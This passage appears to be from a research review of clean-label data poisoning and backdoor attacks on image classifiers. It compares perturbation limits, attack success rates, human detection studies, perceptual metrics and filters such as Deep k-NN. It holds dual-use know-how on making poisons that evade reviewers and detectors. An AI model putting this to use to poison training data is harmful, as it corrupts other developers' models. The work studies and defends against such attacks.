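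When the watermark and the poison change separate values, the sum for a clean image typically varies by about √q, so the watermark is detectable when q exceeds roughly 1/ε_w². When the watermark is added on top of the poison, the sum varies by about √d, and q must exceed roughly √d/ε_w. For a 32-by-32 image and ε_w = 8/255, these thresholds are about 1,000 and 1,800 values. The theorems include further constants, and a 90% guarantee at this radius would need more than the 3,072 values in the image, so the evidence for watermarking small images at 8/255 is experimental.

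Zhu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, using a limit of 8/255 for the noise and another 8/255 for the watermark. The detection score is the chance that a random watermarked image has a higher sum than a random clean one:

| watermarked values | on top: clean accuracy | on top: detection | separate: clean accuracy | separate: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
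| 500 | 11.7% | 0.781 | 10.0% | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 0.950 | 9.4% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 0.999 | 10.0% | 1.000 |
| 2,500 | 10.4% | 1.000 | 88.8% | 1.000 |

Putting the watermark and the poison in separate values makes a short watermark easier to detect, but a long one leaves too few values for the poison. With 2,500 values watermarked, only 572 remained for the noise, and the dataset became learnable again. Adversarial noise weakened sooner, with clean accuracy reaching 21.9% at 1,000 watermarked values and 38.6% at 2,000. Adding the watermark on top of the poison kept both kinds of data unlearnable at every watermark length tested, but it doubled the largest permitted change to 16/255.

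## How the size and type of limit change attack success

The attacks described so far had L-infinity limits from 2/255 to 25.5/255, L2 limits, or no limit. They also differed in networks, training recipes and numbers of poisons, so we can't tell from their success rates how much the limit matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran several attacks under one procedure, then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

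### Four attacks under one procedure

Each success rate is an average over 100 trials. Each trial used one of ten trained copies of a network, a target image, a class to poison and base images from that class, all chosen at random. The original tests of these attacks used fewer trials, with 30 per experiment for feature collision, 50 for Convex Polytope and ten on CIFAR-10 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. With 100 trials, the standard error is about five percentage points for a success rate near 50% and about three for a rate near 90%.

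Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created each attack in roughly its original setting on CIFAR-10, then repeated it with an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

| attack | poisons | what the developers train | original limit | success | success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 50 | every layer of a small AlexNet | L2 penalty, no maximum | 92% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 | last layer of ResNet-18, on 500 images | 25.5/255 | 88% | 80% |
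| label-consistent backdoor | 500 | a narrow ResNet, from scratch | 16/255 | 86% | 10% |
| hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | last layer of a modified AlexNet | 16/255 (but see below) | 69% | 59% |

Some poisons made with the original settings were visibly distorted, including the unrecognisable cat from feature collision mentioned earlier and an airplane that Convex Polytope covered in heavy noise. Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute the cat's distortion to the lack of a maximum perturbation size and the airplane's to the large radius allowed. Part of the attacks' original success therefore came from visible changes that a clean-label attack isn't supposed to make.

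Feature collision has the largest drop, for more than one reason. A limit of 8/255 around the clean base image also rules out nearly all of the 30% overlay of the target, and Shafahi and colleagues had already seen the attack fail without that overlay in one test. The 7% figure is good evidence that this attack needs large changes when every layer trains, but not evidence of whether it would have done better under an L2 limit of similar size.

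Halving the radius may have weakened the label-consistent backdoor's trigger as well as its perturbation. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the limit as applying to the image with the trigger patch included, while Turner and colleagues limited only the perturbation, not the patch. If the limit did cover the patch, halving the radius also made the trigger fainter, and fainter triggers need more poisons. This attack depends heavily on its trigger. Enlarging the patch from three by three pixels to five by five raised success from 86% to 97%, and replacing it with the hidden-trigger attack's patch at the same size lowered success to 2%.

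The other two drops are small enough to be due to chance, since each is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, assuming independent trials. The small drop for Convex Polytope is surprising because the new radius was less than a third of the old one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also describe the hidden-trigger baseline inconsistently. They give its radius as 16/255 when describing the baselines, but in their notes on the 8/255 test they write that success didn't change because the baseline already used 8/255. The accompanying table, however, shows a ten-point drop. A separate test with a different patch implies a baseline of 59%, not 69%. If both runs used 8/255, the ten-point difference is variation between runs. Saha and colleagues' own tests also found that the radius made little difference to this attack, so the conclusion is much the same whichever radius the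 baseline used.

### Architecture, training recipe and dataset size

Other changes to the set-up often mattered more than the limit. In each row below, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the original limits and changed something else:

| change | feature collision | Convex Polytope | label-consistent | hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | no change to make | 80% | 18% |
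| normalised inputs, random crops and flips, SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| features learned from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | no change to make | 2% |

The 12% for Convex Polytope comes from the detailed results, but the main text gives 19.09%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image classifiers, makes models harder to poison than Adam does. Adam was the optimiser in the original tests of the first two attacks. Their results support this conclusion only for Convex Polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time when they made the other changes but kept Adam. Feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam (51% compared with 42%).

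The ordinary training recipe lowered Convex Polytope's success by 76 points, while the tighter limit lowered it by eight. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, using a ResNet-18 victim lowered success by 51 points and the tighter limit lowered it by at most ten. A tight limit sharply reduced feature collision's success, but so did switching to ResNet-18 or just flipping the target image left to right, which reduced success to 7%.

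Even the size of the dataset changes the ranking. Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images each time, but varied how many images there were:

| poisons and training images | feature collision | Convex Polytope | label-consistent | hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

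Convex Polytope drops from the most successful attack to the least successful as the dataset grows. One likely reason is that a larger dataset contains more clean images whose features lie near the target's, which Aghakhani and colleagues blame for most failures of a similar attack. The label-consistent backdoor shows the opposite pattern, succeeding 4% of the time with 200 poisons, 30% with 300 and 68% with 400. It seems to need a minimum number of images with the trigger, whatever share of the data they make up.

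Comparing two attacks therefore requires knowing the radius, the poisoning percentage, the number of training images, and whether the developers train the whole network.

### Results at a common radius

The benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built from these tests sets the L-infinity limit at 8/255 for every attack. In its main transfer-learning test, the network learns its features from CIFAR-100, and the developers then train only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Hong and colleagues later repeated the test. The first column of results comes from the figures that Schwarzschild and colleagues publish with their code, and both columns assume that the attacker knows the network:

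| attack | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| feature collision | 22% | 13% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 24% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 100% |
| label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 2% |
| hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 5% |

Against networks unknown to the attacker, no attack exceeded 9.5% in either set of results.

The 15-point gap for Bullseye Polytope is too large to be chance, so the two set-ups must have differed. The classifiers differed in their accuracy on clean images. Schwarzschild and colleagues report about 80% for a ResNet-18 trained this way, while Hong and colleagues' classifier was about 70% accurate. Differences of ten or fifteen points between papers are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a norm or radius, even when both papers follow the same benchmark.

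A weak classifier also makes low success rates hard to interpret. If a classifier is wrong on 30% of images and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, it will give about 3% of targets the attacker's label without any poisoning. The label-consistent backdoor's success rates of 2% and 5% could therefore occur even if the attack had no effect. Hong and colleagues avoided this small training set in their main experiments for a similar reason.

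An attacker can make up for a small radius with more poisons, at least in feature collision. With the limit still at 8/255 and the dataset still at 2,500 images, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rose from 23% with 50 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But 250 poisons meant altering every image in the class. In a check of Google Images, the most common source supplied at most 14 of the first 100 results for any CIFAR-10 class, so an attacker who controls one website would rarely control close to a whole class. Extra poisons did little for the two backdoor attacks, whose success rates stayed at or below 10%.

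### The same attacks under both norms

Hong and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of the two norms, because they ran the same attacks under both. They used an L-infinity limit of 16/255 because attacks at 8/255 did not succeed often enough to test a defence properly. Their L2 radii ranged from about 3.5 to 6.5. For each attack, they made 100 sets of poisons on CIFAR-10, with random classes and at most 500 poisoned images. In June 2025 they revised the paper under the title *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. The figures below are from the first version, published in March 2024, and show success without any defence:

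| attack | training | attacker knows the network | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature collision | transfer | yes | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| Convex Polytope | transfer | yes | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Bullseye Polytope | transfer | yes | 100% | 100% |
| gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | from scratch | yes | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | yes | 35.0% | 40.5% |
| feature collision | transfer | no | 2.5% | 10.0% |
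| Convex Polytope | transfer | no | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | transfer | no | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | from scratch | no | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | no | 18.5% | 39.5% |

The L2 attacks did at least as well as the L-infinity attacks in every row. The gaps for feature collision against a known network and Sleeper Agent against unknown networks are clearly too large to be due to chance. Most of the other gaps could each be due to chance, including the six-point gap for gradient matching against a known network, but chance would rarely put L2 ahead in nine rows out of ten.

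Much of this lead may come from the size of the L2 limit rather than its type. Hong and colleagues raised the radius from 3.48, which matches the L-infinity limit, to 6.43, mainly for transfer learning, to make up for weak results. With a similar increase in the L-infinity limit, to about 30/255, feature collision might also have worked nearly every time. The from-scratch rows probably give a fairer comparison, and the gaps there are mostly modest.

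The weak results at an L2 limit of 3.48 must come from the search for poisons, because that limit is looser than the L-infinity one. Hong and colleagues kept the attack settings from the original studies, and most of those attacks had been designed for L-infinity limits or for no limit. Step sizes and numbers of steps that work well under an L-infinity limit may work badly under an L2 limit, but nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the weak results.

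At matched radii, an L2 attacker can run the L-infinity attack and use its poisons unchanged, because they already satisfy the L2 limit. An L2 search could also start from those poisons and keep its own results only if they work better. Anyone judging the danger from L2-limited poisons should therefore use the higher of the two measured success rates, since a low rate from an L2 search alone reflects the quality of the search more than the level of danger.

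Hong and colleagues suspect that attacks also leave much of the L-infinity limit unused. Their defence stopped many attacks at noise levels where its proof gave no guarantee. This could mean that much stronger poisons exist within the same limits, or that a more careful proof would guarantee more.

### How success rises with the radius

A few attacks have results at both common L-infinity limits. The first three rows give the share of targets or trigger images that received the attacker's label. The last gives the share of patched images that a two-class classifier got wrong:

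| attack | what the developers train | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient matching, one target | ResNet-18 from scratch | 45% | 65% or 90% |
| Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 from scratch | 37% | 85% |
| gradient matching, sunglasses as trigger | a pretrained face-recognition model | at most 23% for four of five pairs | 85% to 99% |
| hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer of AlexNet | 54.0% | 56.3% |

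The effect of the radius on gradient matching is easy to overstate when results come from different experimental setups. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% success at 16/255, while Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 45% at 8/255 in their benchmark, a difference of 45 points. Hong and colleagues adapted that benchmark and got 65% at 16/255, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 45%. By that comparison, doubling the radius added 20 points.

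Radius seems to matter most when the network can change its features during training. In the hidden-trigger test, the features stay fixed and the attacker knows them, so small pixel changes can already move a poison far in the network's feature space, and a larger limit adds little. A larger limit also made no difference for Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded every time against a known network at both 8/255 and 16/255 in Hong and colleagues' tests. When the developers train from scratch, the attacker has to influence a network that hasn't been trained yet, and a larger perturbation gives more room for error. The face-recognition result shows that the radius can still matter with a pretrained network.

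The linear approximation described earlier suggests why some attacks are so sensitive to the radius and others are not. For small changes, each poison's contribution to the attacker's objective grows in proportion to the radius, but an attack succeeds only if the target gets the attacker's label. Doubling the radius will therefore change the success rate a lot if many targets are just short of the decision boundary, but very little if nearly all of them are already past it or still far short of it. The success rate should follow an S-shaped curve as the radius grows, with the steep part at a different radius for each attack and training recipe, though two measured points are too few to draw that curve.

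The radius can also seem to matter less than it does when other conditions change with it. Convex Polytope succeeded 80% of the time at a radius of 8/255 with 500 training images, 24% to 33% of the time at 8/255 with 2,500, and 12.2% of the time at 16/255 with about 50,000. Each test allowed the attacker to poison about 1% of the images. The drop from 80% to 12.2% is much more likely due to the larger dataset than to the larger radius.

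Image size also complicates comparisons. Shafahi and colleagues' dog-versus-fish attack never failed at 2/255, a quarter of the benchmark's per-pixel limit. However, its network, InceptionV3, normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. At that size, 2/255 allows an L2 change of about 4.1, more than twice the 1.74 that 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

Hong and colleagues saw higher success on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. With a limit of 16/255 and a known network, feature collision succeeded 79% of the time and Convex Polytope 95%, compared with 68.8% and 12.2% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the higher success to the dataset's difficulty, as it has 20 times as many classes. The larger images also allow twice the L2 change at the same L-infinity limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

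When a backdoor's trigger is itself a faint pattern made to mislead the network, a larger radius both strengthens the poisoning and makes the trigger better at fooling unpoisoned networks. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports tests of such triggers at five L-infinity limits from 10/255 to 30/255. The highest success rate was 98.98% on poisoned models and 45.65% on clean ones. A plot of success against radius for this kind of attack needs a second curve for clean models, because only the gap between the two curves is due to the poisons.

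Many researchers use a limit of 16/255. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024), which uses a clean-label backdoor to check whether a model was trained on particular data, reports that success rises with the radius, and attributes this to poisons getting closer to the target class in feature space. It also warns that too large a radius may destroy what the original image showed, and adopts 16/255 because earlier work did. Using the conventional limit is reasonable when comparing methods, but it doesn't show that a change of 16 levels is hard to see.

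## Whether people notice the change

Whether people notice a change of 8 or 16 levels depends partly on their task. When a paper describes a perturbation as "imperceptible", the word may mean that a person would still give the image the same label, would see no difference when comparing it with the original side by side, or would not suspect the image if they saw it alone.

Clean-label poisoning strictly requires only that the label still fits the image, but someone reviewing a dataset may remove an image because it looks odd. Reviewers usually have to judge an image without seeing the original, which only the attacker has. If they had the originals, they could find the changes by having a computer subtract one file from the other.

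### A test of 20 attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, re-created 20 attacks on six datasets and asked people to find the altered images. The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and three collections of coloured digits. The participants, computer science students at three institutions, gave 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. A trial with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had produced almost random answers.

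Each questionnaire had 20 items and came in one of three versions:

| version | what participants saw | what they decided | altered images flagged | clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side by side | a clean image and its altered copy (10% of pairs were identical) | whether the two look identical | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| with references | three clean images from the same dataset, then single images | whether each looks benign or suspicious | 62.2% | 12.5% |
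| alone | single images only | whether each looks benign or suspicious | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Most of these twenty attacks were not poisons. Ten alter images given to a trained model, and the other ten are backdoors, only two of which use clean-label poisons. The averages also include coloured patches and photo filters, which are not designed to keep the norm small.

Six of the attacks on already trained models add noise with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Liu and colleagues average the results for these six with those for three other noise attacks. Across all nine, participants noticed a difference in 62.0% of the side-by-side pairs and flagged 49.4% of the images when they had references. These averages probably understate how visible noise at 8/255 is, because one of the nine attacks makes much smaller changes.

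Participants flagged between 70% and 80% of images from a group of three noise-based backdoors, which included Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. For that attack, they judged the poisoned training images, which are what a dataset reviewer would see. The mean squared change in these images was 121, a typical change of √121 = 11 levels per pixel value, so the L-infinity limit must have been above 8/255. It was probably 16/255, as in most of Saha and colleagues' own experiments, so the result is evidence about the larger of the two common limits.

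The two hardest attacks to see were the Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the image. Their side-by-side detection rates were 23.3% and 28.5%, but Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which attack.

This result doesn't show that L2 attacks are harder to see. Carlini–Wagner limits the L2 norm, but it also searches for the smallest change that fools the model, while the attacks at 8/255 can change the image up to a fixed limit. Its typical change was 1.9 levels per value, compared with 5.9 for projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the attacks at 8/255, though its largest single change was slightly bigger on average. Poisons are more like the fixed-limit attacks, because the attacker can't easily find the smallest change that will still work when someone else trains a model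 on the images.

Studies differ on how visible such noise is. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people saw altered images one at a time and judged whether each was "natural and realistic". They judged images with PGD noise at a setting of 16 to be so in 77.3% of cases, rejecting a smaller share than Liu and colleagues' students did at 8/255. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference, since a grainy photograph can look both natural and suspicious. The students also knew they were looking for attacks.

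In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered images with the originals and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for L-infinity limits up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. But *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image when preparing 330 people for a similar task. People seem to start noticing the change at a limit of about 8/255, and they often notice it at 16/255.

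### What a reviewer would catch

Participants in Liu and colleagues' study flagged about 6 percentage points more of the altered images without references than with them, but also about 11 points more of the clean ones. Liu and colleagues use the rise in detection to reject the common claim that people are easier to fool when they don't know the dataset, but the larger rise in false alarms shows that participants had become more suspicious and no better at telling the images apart.

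The false alarm rate also varied between datasets. Without references, participants flagged 48.8% of the clean images in a digit dataset with patches of photographs as backgrounds. On ImageNet, the rate stayed below 5.5% in every version.

If a reviewer checked 50,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned, and flagged 75% of the poisoned images and 12.5% of the clean ones, they would find 375 poisoned images but also flag about 6,200 clean ones. Only one in 17 or 18 flagged images would be poisoned. The review would take about 46 hours at the students' median pace with references, which was 20 images in 66 seconds.

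A developer who can do without an eighth of the data could delete every flagged image, which would leave 125 poisons. That could still be enough for an attack such as Sleeper Agent, which sometimes worked with as few as 50. Real reviewers might also do worse than the students, because at this poisoning rate they would see 99 clean images for every poison and might stop paying attention.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident people are. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) points out that an attack with invisible changes could get the same score as one that barely convinces the average viewer that the image is unmodified. It proposes a slider on which people rate how modified an image looks. It also screens out colour-blind participants, who would probably miss more of the changes.

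### Equal norms that look different

Shuffling the changes among the pixels or reversing their signs leaves their L2 and L-infinity norms the same. But the image can look very different, because people see patterns and objects rather than individual pixel values.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested when people notice a perturbation in photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one level at a time and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could also go back to the original. The results come from the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

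Two of the perturbations changed exactly 288 red values in the cat photograph, all by the same amount. One scattered them at random and the other put them around the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at 62 levels and the changes around the eyes at 37. At 50 levels, the two images therefore compare like this:

| position of the changes | L-infinity norm | L2 norm (50 × √288) | does the median participant notice? |
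|---|---|---|---|
| scattered at random | 50 | about 849 | no |
| around the eyes | 50 | about 849 | yes |

No choice of radius can fix this, because any limit on either norm allows both images or forbids both.

Colour also affects whether people notice a change. On the panda image, people noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 levels. They noticed at 31 levels when the changes covered red, green and blue together at 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values.

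Smooth changes over a whole image are much harder to see than noise. On the macaw, one perturbation faded the picture by making every dark value lighter and every light value darker by the same amount. The median participant noticed it when the L2 norm reached about 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value. For noise in a pattern from PGD, the threshold was about 1,049, or a typical change of two levels. This supports MetaPoison's choice to limit smooth colour changes separately from noise.

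Edges can make a smaller perturbation easier to see than a larger one. People noticed the same kind of fading at 6 levels when it covered only a square in the middle of the panda photograph, but at 9.5 levels when it covered the whole photograph. At 8 levels, fading the whole photograph gives the same L-infinity norm as fading the square and three times the L2 norm, but fewer people would notice it. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white panda made the outline of the square stand out.

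The two norms also err in different directions when used to compare a small, strong perturbation with a large, faint one. On the cat image, people noticed an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle at a change of 35 levels and a 101-by-101-pixel square at a change of 12 levels. At those levels, the rectangle's change was about three times as large as the square's in L-infinity distance, but the square's was about three and a half times as large in L2 distance. Many participants never noticed a 128-level change to the red value of one pixel.

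Whether people notice the change also depends on the base image. Liu and colleagues found that people notice noise easily on a blue sky or a white wall but less easily in a detailed photograph, where it blends into the texture. Small patches were harder to notice in ImageNet photographs than in tiny images. An attacker could therefore make poisons less visible, without changing the radius, by choosing large, detailed photographs as bases. How the image is displayed also matters, since a checkerboard of single pixels may blur into an even tone at normal size but become obvious when a reviewer enlarges the image.

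A small L-infinity limit does have one advantage over an L2 limit, which is that it prevents a short black stroke on white paper from turning a 4 into a 9. The stroke would change some pixels by nearly their full range, but the change can be small in L2 distance. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found pairs of different handwritten digits that were closer together in L2 distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

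### Measures that try to match human vision

Researchers have tried to replace norms with measures closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. A newer measure, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that LPIPS first rescales the activations at each position to the same length, and can weight them to fit collected human judgements of similarity. An attacker or defender can limit the LPIPS distance instead of the norm.

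Liu and colleagues checked how well 24 measures ranked the attacks by visibility. In this table, 1 would mean that a measure ranked the attacks exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship. The signs for SSIM are reversed, because a high SSIM means two images are similar.

| measure | all attacks, side by side | all attacks, with references | all attacks, alone | noise attacks only, with references |
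|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

L2 predicts whether people notice a change as well as more elaborate measures do when people can compare the images directly. Every measure does worse when people see single images, which is understandable because all of them measure distance from an original that the viewer can't see. For example, participants noticed an Instagram filter 98.6% of the time when the original was beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time when it wasn't.

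The figure of 0.05 for L-infinity is weaker evidence against the norm than it looks, because half of the 12 noise attacks had the same limit of 8/255, so their L-infinity norms could hardly differ. For the same reason, readers can't use a shared limit of 8/255 to judge which of two clean-label attacks is easier to see.

None of the perceptual measures is reliable enough to replace a test with people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) found a higher SSIM between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it (0.77). Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor distance in a network's feature space predicted when people notice a change. The 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes, fit best among the measures they tried, but it still varied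 considerably.

An attacker can also search for a measure's mistakes. *E-LPIPS* (2019) built images that LPIPS rated as close to a photograph as a slightly noisy copy, but that looked clearly different to people. It also made small visual changes that LPIPS rated as large. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two images a metric rates as more like a third. This weakness seems especially serious for poisons, since many already rely on small pixel changes that greatly alter a network's activations.

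### Changes that alter the label

A small norm does not guarantee that people will still give an image the same label. Sharif and colleagues showed separate groups of people three versions of CIFAR-10 images and asked them to pick one of ten labels. One group saw clean images. Another saw images that fooled a classifier but were meant to look like the originals. The last group saw images at the same distance that were meant to mislead people too. To make these, the researchers used a similar search but started from, or steered towards, images with a low SSIM to the original. The table shows how often people chose the correct label:

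| distance from the clean image | clean | meant to fool the classifier only | meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 25.5/255 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These distances are larger than the usual limits, but some poisoning studies have used similar ones. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope mostly used an L-infinity limit of 25.5/255, and Hong and colleagues raised their L2 radius to 6.43. Such limits permit the changes behind the low figures in the last column, but those figures don't describe the images these attacks produce, since a poisoner has no reason to change the label people see. The 79% is more worrying for clean-label claims because those images were supposed to remain recognisable.

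Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a larger effect in photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. The perturbations had an L2 radius of 30, which matches an L-infinity limit of about 20/255. People nearly always still saw the original animal when the perturbations were made with an ordinary network. With an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which people reported 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

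The brief viewing time doesn't seem to explain this, since the effect was about the same from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The result shows that some images within a norm limit keep their label and others lose it, and that which kind the attacker gets can depend on the network used to build the perturbation. Most poisons are built with ordinary networks, but the label-consistent backdoor used adversarially trained ones. Turner and colleagues found that a few of its images looked mislabelled at the middle radii they tested, which were well below 20/255.

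### Changes that sway people without altering the label

Perturbations that don't change an image's label can still influence people slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of one photograph and let them take as long as they liked to choose between them. In one experiment, the photograph might be a vase, with one copy altered so that networks classified it as a cat and the other so that they classified it as a truck, and participants had to pick the more cat-like copy.

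With limits from 2 to 16 levels, people agreed with the networks a few percentage points more often than chance, and larger limits had more effect. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that agreement was reliably above chance even at 2 levels. Participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

Agreement between people and networks can depend on the test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined earlier evidence and found that the agreement was weak, and that it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the answer choices people were given. Veerabadran and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing some perturbations with their mirror images, which have the same norm but no longer line up with the picture. People still preferred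 the same copy as the networks.

This bias is far too weak to make a clean label false. Everyone in the vase experiment could still see a vase, and the researchers detected the effect only by making people choose between two things that neither image showed. A perturbation of 8/255 or 16/255 from an ordinary network will therefore rarely change the label a person gives a clear photograph. The bias could matter more for ambiguous images, such as Koh and Liang's photograph of a dog and a fish, where a small perturbation might change some people's answers.

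## Whether automated detectors find the poisons

A norm limit restricts how far a poison can be from its clean original, but developers who collect images from the web usually have only the poison. They can't calculate the perturbation from that file alone, because any image within the allowed distance could be the original. Faint noise is weak evidence of poisoning, since ordinary photographs also contain camera noise and compression marks.

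Comparing an image file with a trusted copy of the original reveals every changed value, however small the radius. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, also reveals tampering, because changing one pixel value by one level changes the code. But harmless resizing changes the code too, and the hash doesn't show how large a change was. Neither check helps if the attacker altered the image before anyone copied it or recorded its hash, for example by photographing a dog and publishing only the poisoned version.

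Detectors for untrusted images therefore mostly examine a network's internal activations or gradients, where small pixel changes can have large effects.

### What surrounding a target gives away

Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope try to surround a target, such as a frog photograph, with poisoned ship images in feature space, so that any flat boundary with all the poisons on one side has the target there too. This geometry can also expose the poisons. Suppose a detector computes one average for the features of all ships and another for all frogs, then checks which average each training image is nearer to. The points equally far from both averages form a flat boundary, and the target, an ordinary frog, lies on the frogs' side. At least one poison, though labeled a ship, must therefore lie on that side too, however little its pixels changed.

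This argument guarantees only one exposed poison. It also assumes that the poisons surround the target exactly and that the detector uses the attacker's network. It doesn't cover attacks such as Witches' Brew, which don't try to place the poisons at a particular position in feature space.

### Comparing each image with its neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed a filter that compares each training image's label with those of its neighbours. The filter passes the images through a trained network and finds the k images whose features are closest to each one. If an image's label isn't the most common among those k, the filter deletes the image. For example, it deletes a poisoned ship image whose features place it among frogs, because most of its neighbours are labelled as frogs.

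The developers need a network that already produces useful features, and they have to choose k. If n poisons gather around a target, a k above 2n keeps them in the minority, but the developers don't know n. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of images in the largest class. With a much larger k, the filter deletes many clean images, because each class has too few images to fill the neighbourhood. If the target's class is rare, too few of its images surround the poisons to outvote them. Duplicating that class's images before filtering fixes this.

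In the original tests, the filter stopped every attack. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. But deleting 10% of the images at random also stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks, so if attacks succeed less often after filtering, that doesn't prove the filter found the poisons.

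The feature-collision result is also weak evidence about norm-bounded poisons, because the poisons in that test began as blends with the target and had no limit on their distance from their base images. *SAGE* reports that Deep k-NN removed only 34 of 500 feature-collision poisons under a hard limit of 8/255. Most of the poisons it missed had probably never reached the target's features, since the attack succeeded in only 15% of trials without a defence.

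### The same filter against two attacks

Hong and colleagues ran Deep k-NN with k = 500 on CIFAR-10, against 500 poisons from each of two attacks with an L-infinity limit of 16/255:

| | Witches' Brew | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| poisons removed | 31 | 431 |
| poisons left | 469 | 69 |
| clean images removed | 464 | 63 |
| attack success, before and after | 65% → 3% | 100% → 25% |
| accuracy, before and after | 92.3% → 86.3% | 93.5% → 93.7% |

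Bullseye Polytope centres the poisons' features on the target's. The developers reuse the network that the attacker worked with, so the filter looks for neighbours in the same feature space where the attacker moved the poisons. Most of the poisons end up with neighbours from the target's class.

Witches' Brew aligns only the poisons' combined training gradient with that of the mislabelled target, so a poisoned dog image can keep features like those of other dog images and still help move the weights the way the attacker wants. The filter missed 94% of the poisons, though it did better than deleting 495 images at random, which would have caught about five.

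The success rates are harder to explain, because Witches' Brew almost stopped working even though 469 poisons remained. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that only about 8% of poisons, or 40 out of 500, matter in training from scratch, so the 31 deleted images may have included many of the important ones. But that can't explain why accuracy fell by six points when the filter deleted only 1% of the images. The network trained after filtering probably differed from the unfiltered one in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues ran Deep k-NN against the same attack at 8/255, accuracy fell by less than a point and attack success fell only from 25% to 21%. Those results are closer to what I would expect from a filter that misses most poisons.

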